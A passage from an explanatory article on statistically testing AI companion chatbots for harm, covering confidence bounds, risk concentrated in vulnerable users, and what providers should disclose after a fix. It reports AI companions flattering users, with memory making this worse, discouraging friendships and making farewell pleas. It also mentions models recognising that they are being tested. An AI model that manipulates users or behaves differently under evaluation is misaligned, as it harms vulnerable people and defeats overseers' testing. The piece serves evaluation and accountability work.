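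The provider would need about 300,000 tests with no harmful replies to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000, that many clean tests would happen by luck only about 5% of the time. If one reply were harmful, the provider would need about 474,000 tests in total. By the same reasoning, Nadia's 500 clean chats would show only that Theo discourages friendships in fewer than about 0.6% of such conversations.

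All of this assumes that every conversation carries the same risk, whatever happened in the others. That assumption fails for a vulnerable user, who returns to the same painful subject with a companion that may remember what she said last time. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases. The risk is also higher for people who argue with the chatbot. Anthropic found flattery in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of the others.

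Suppose instead that 99% of users face no risk, while the other 1% have a one in 100 chance of being harmed in each conversation. The average risk is still one in 10,000, but over 1,000 conversations, a user in the vulnerable group is almost certain to be harmed. After a tenfold improvement, the provider could truthfully announce that harm now occurs in only one conversation in 100,000, but about 63% of the vulnerable group would still be harmed over 1,000 conversations.

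The same problem affects the tests. If the provider drew its 300,000 conversations from ordinary users, it could entirely miss the danger to vulnerable ones. Repeating 300 scripts 1,000 times each also doesn't produce 300,000 independent tests. Testers should measure the rate of harm separately for vulnerable users' conversations, including very long ones, and report it alongside the average.

### What a provider should publish

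Before a harmed user relies on a promise that it won't happen again, the provider should publish:

- *What it changed.* It should describe the harm precisely enough for someone else to count it, name the versions before and after, and say whether it used retraining, instructions, a filter or a rollback. It should also say which products the correction covers.
- *Results for both versions on the same conversations.* These should include the number of tests and failures as well as percentages, with separate figures for long conversations and vulnerable users. An outsider should run at least some of the tests on conversations that the provider hasn't seen.
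- *Signs that the model recognised the tests.* The provider should report how often this happened and compare the test results with rates of harm in real use.
- *What got worse.* A correction for flattery might make the companion needlessly harsh, or weaken its responses in a crisis.
- *A schedule for testing again.* Every new model, system prompt or memory feature should trigger the same tests before release. If the harm returns, the provider should tell the users it made the promise to.

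OpenAI's October 2025 figures provide much of this, as they cover two named versions and include estimates from real use and ratings by outside clinicians. But the company wrote the standard and chose the test conversations. A caution in the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also applies to any such result: an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

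Jessie's provider could meet most of these conditions for the farewell pleas within weeks, because the pleas are common and easy to count. It should promise less about rarer harms. It could tell a bereaved family what it changed, how many tests it ran and how low a rate of harmful replies those tests can demonstrate, but it couldn't honestly promise that no other child would ever get such a reply.
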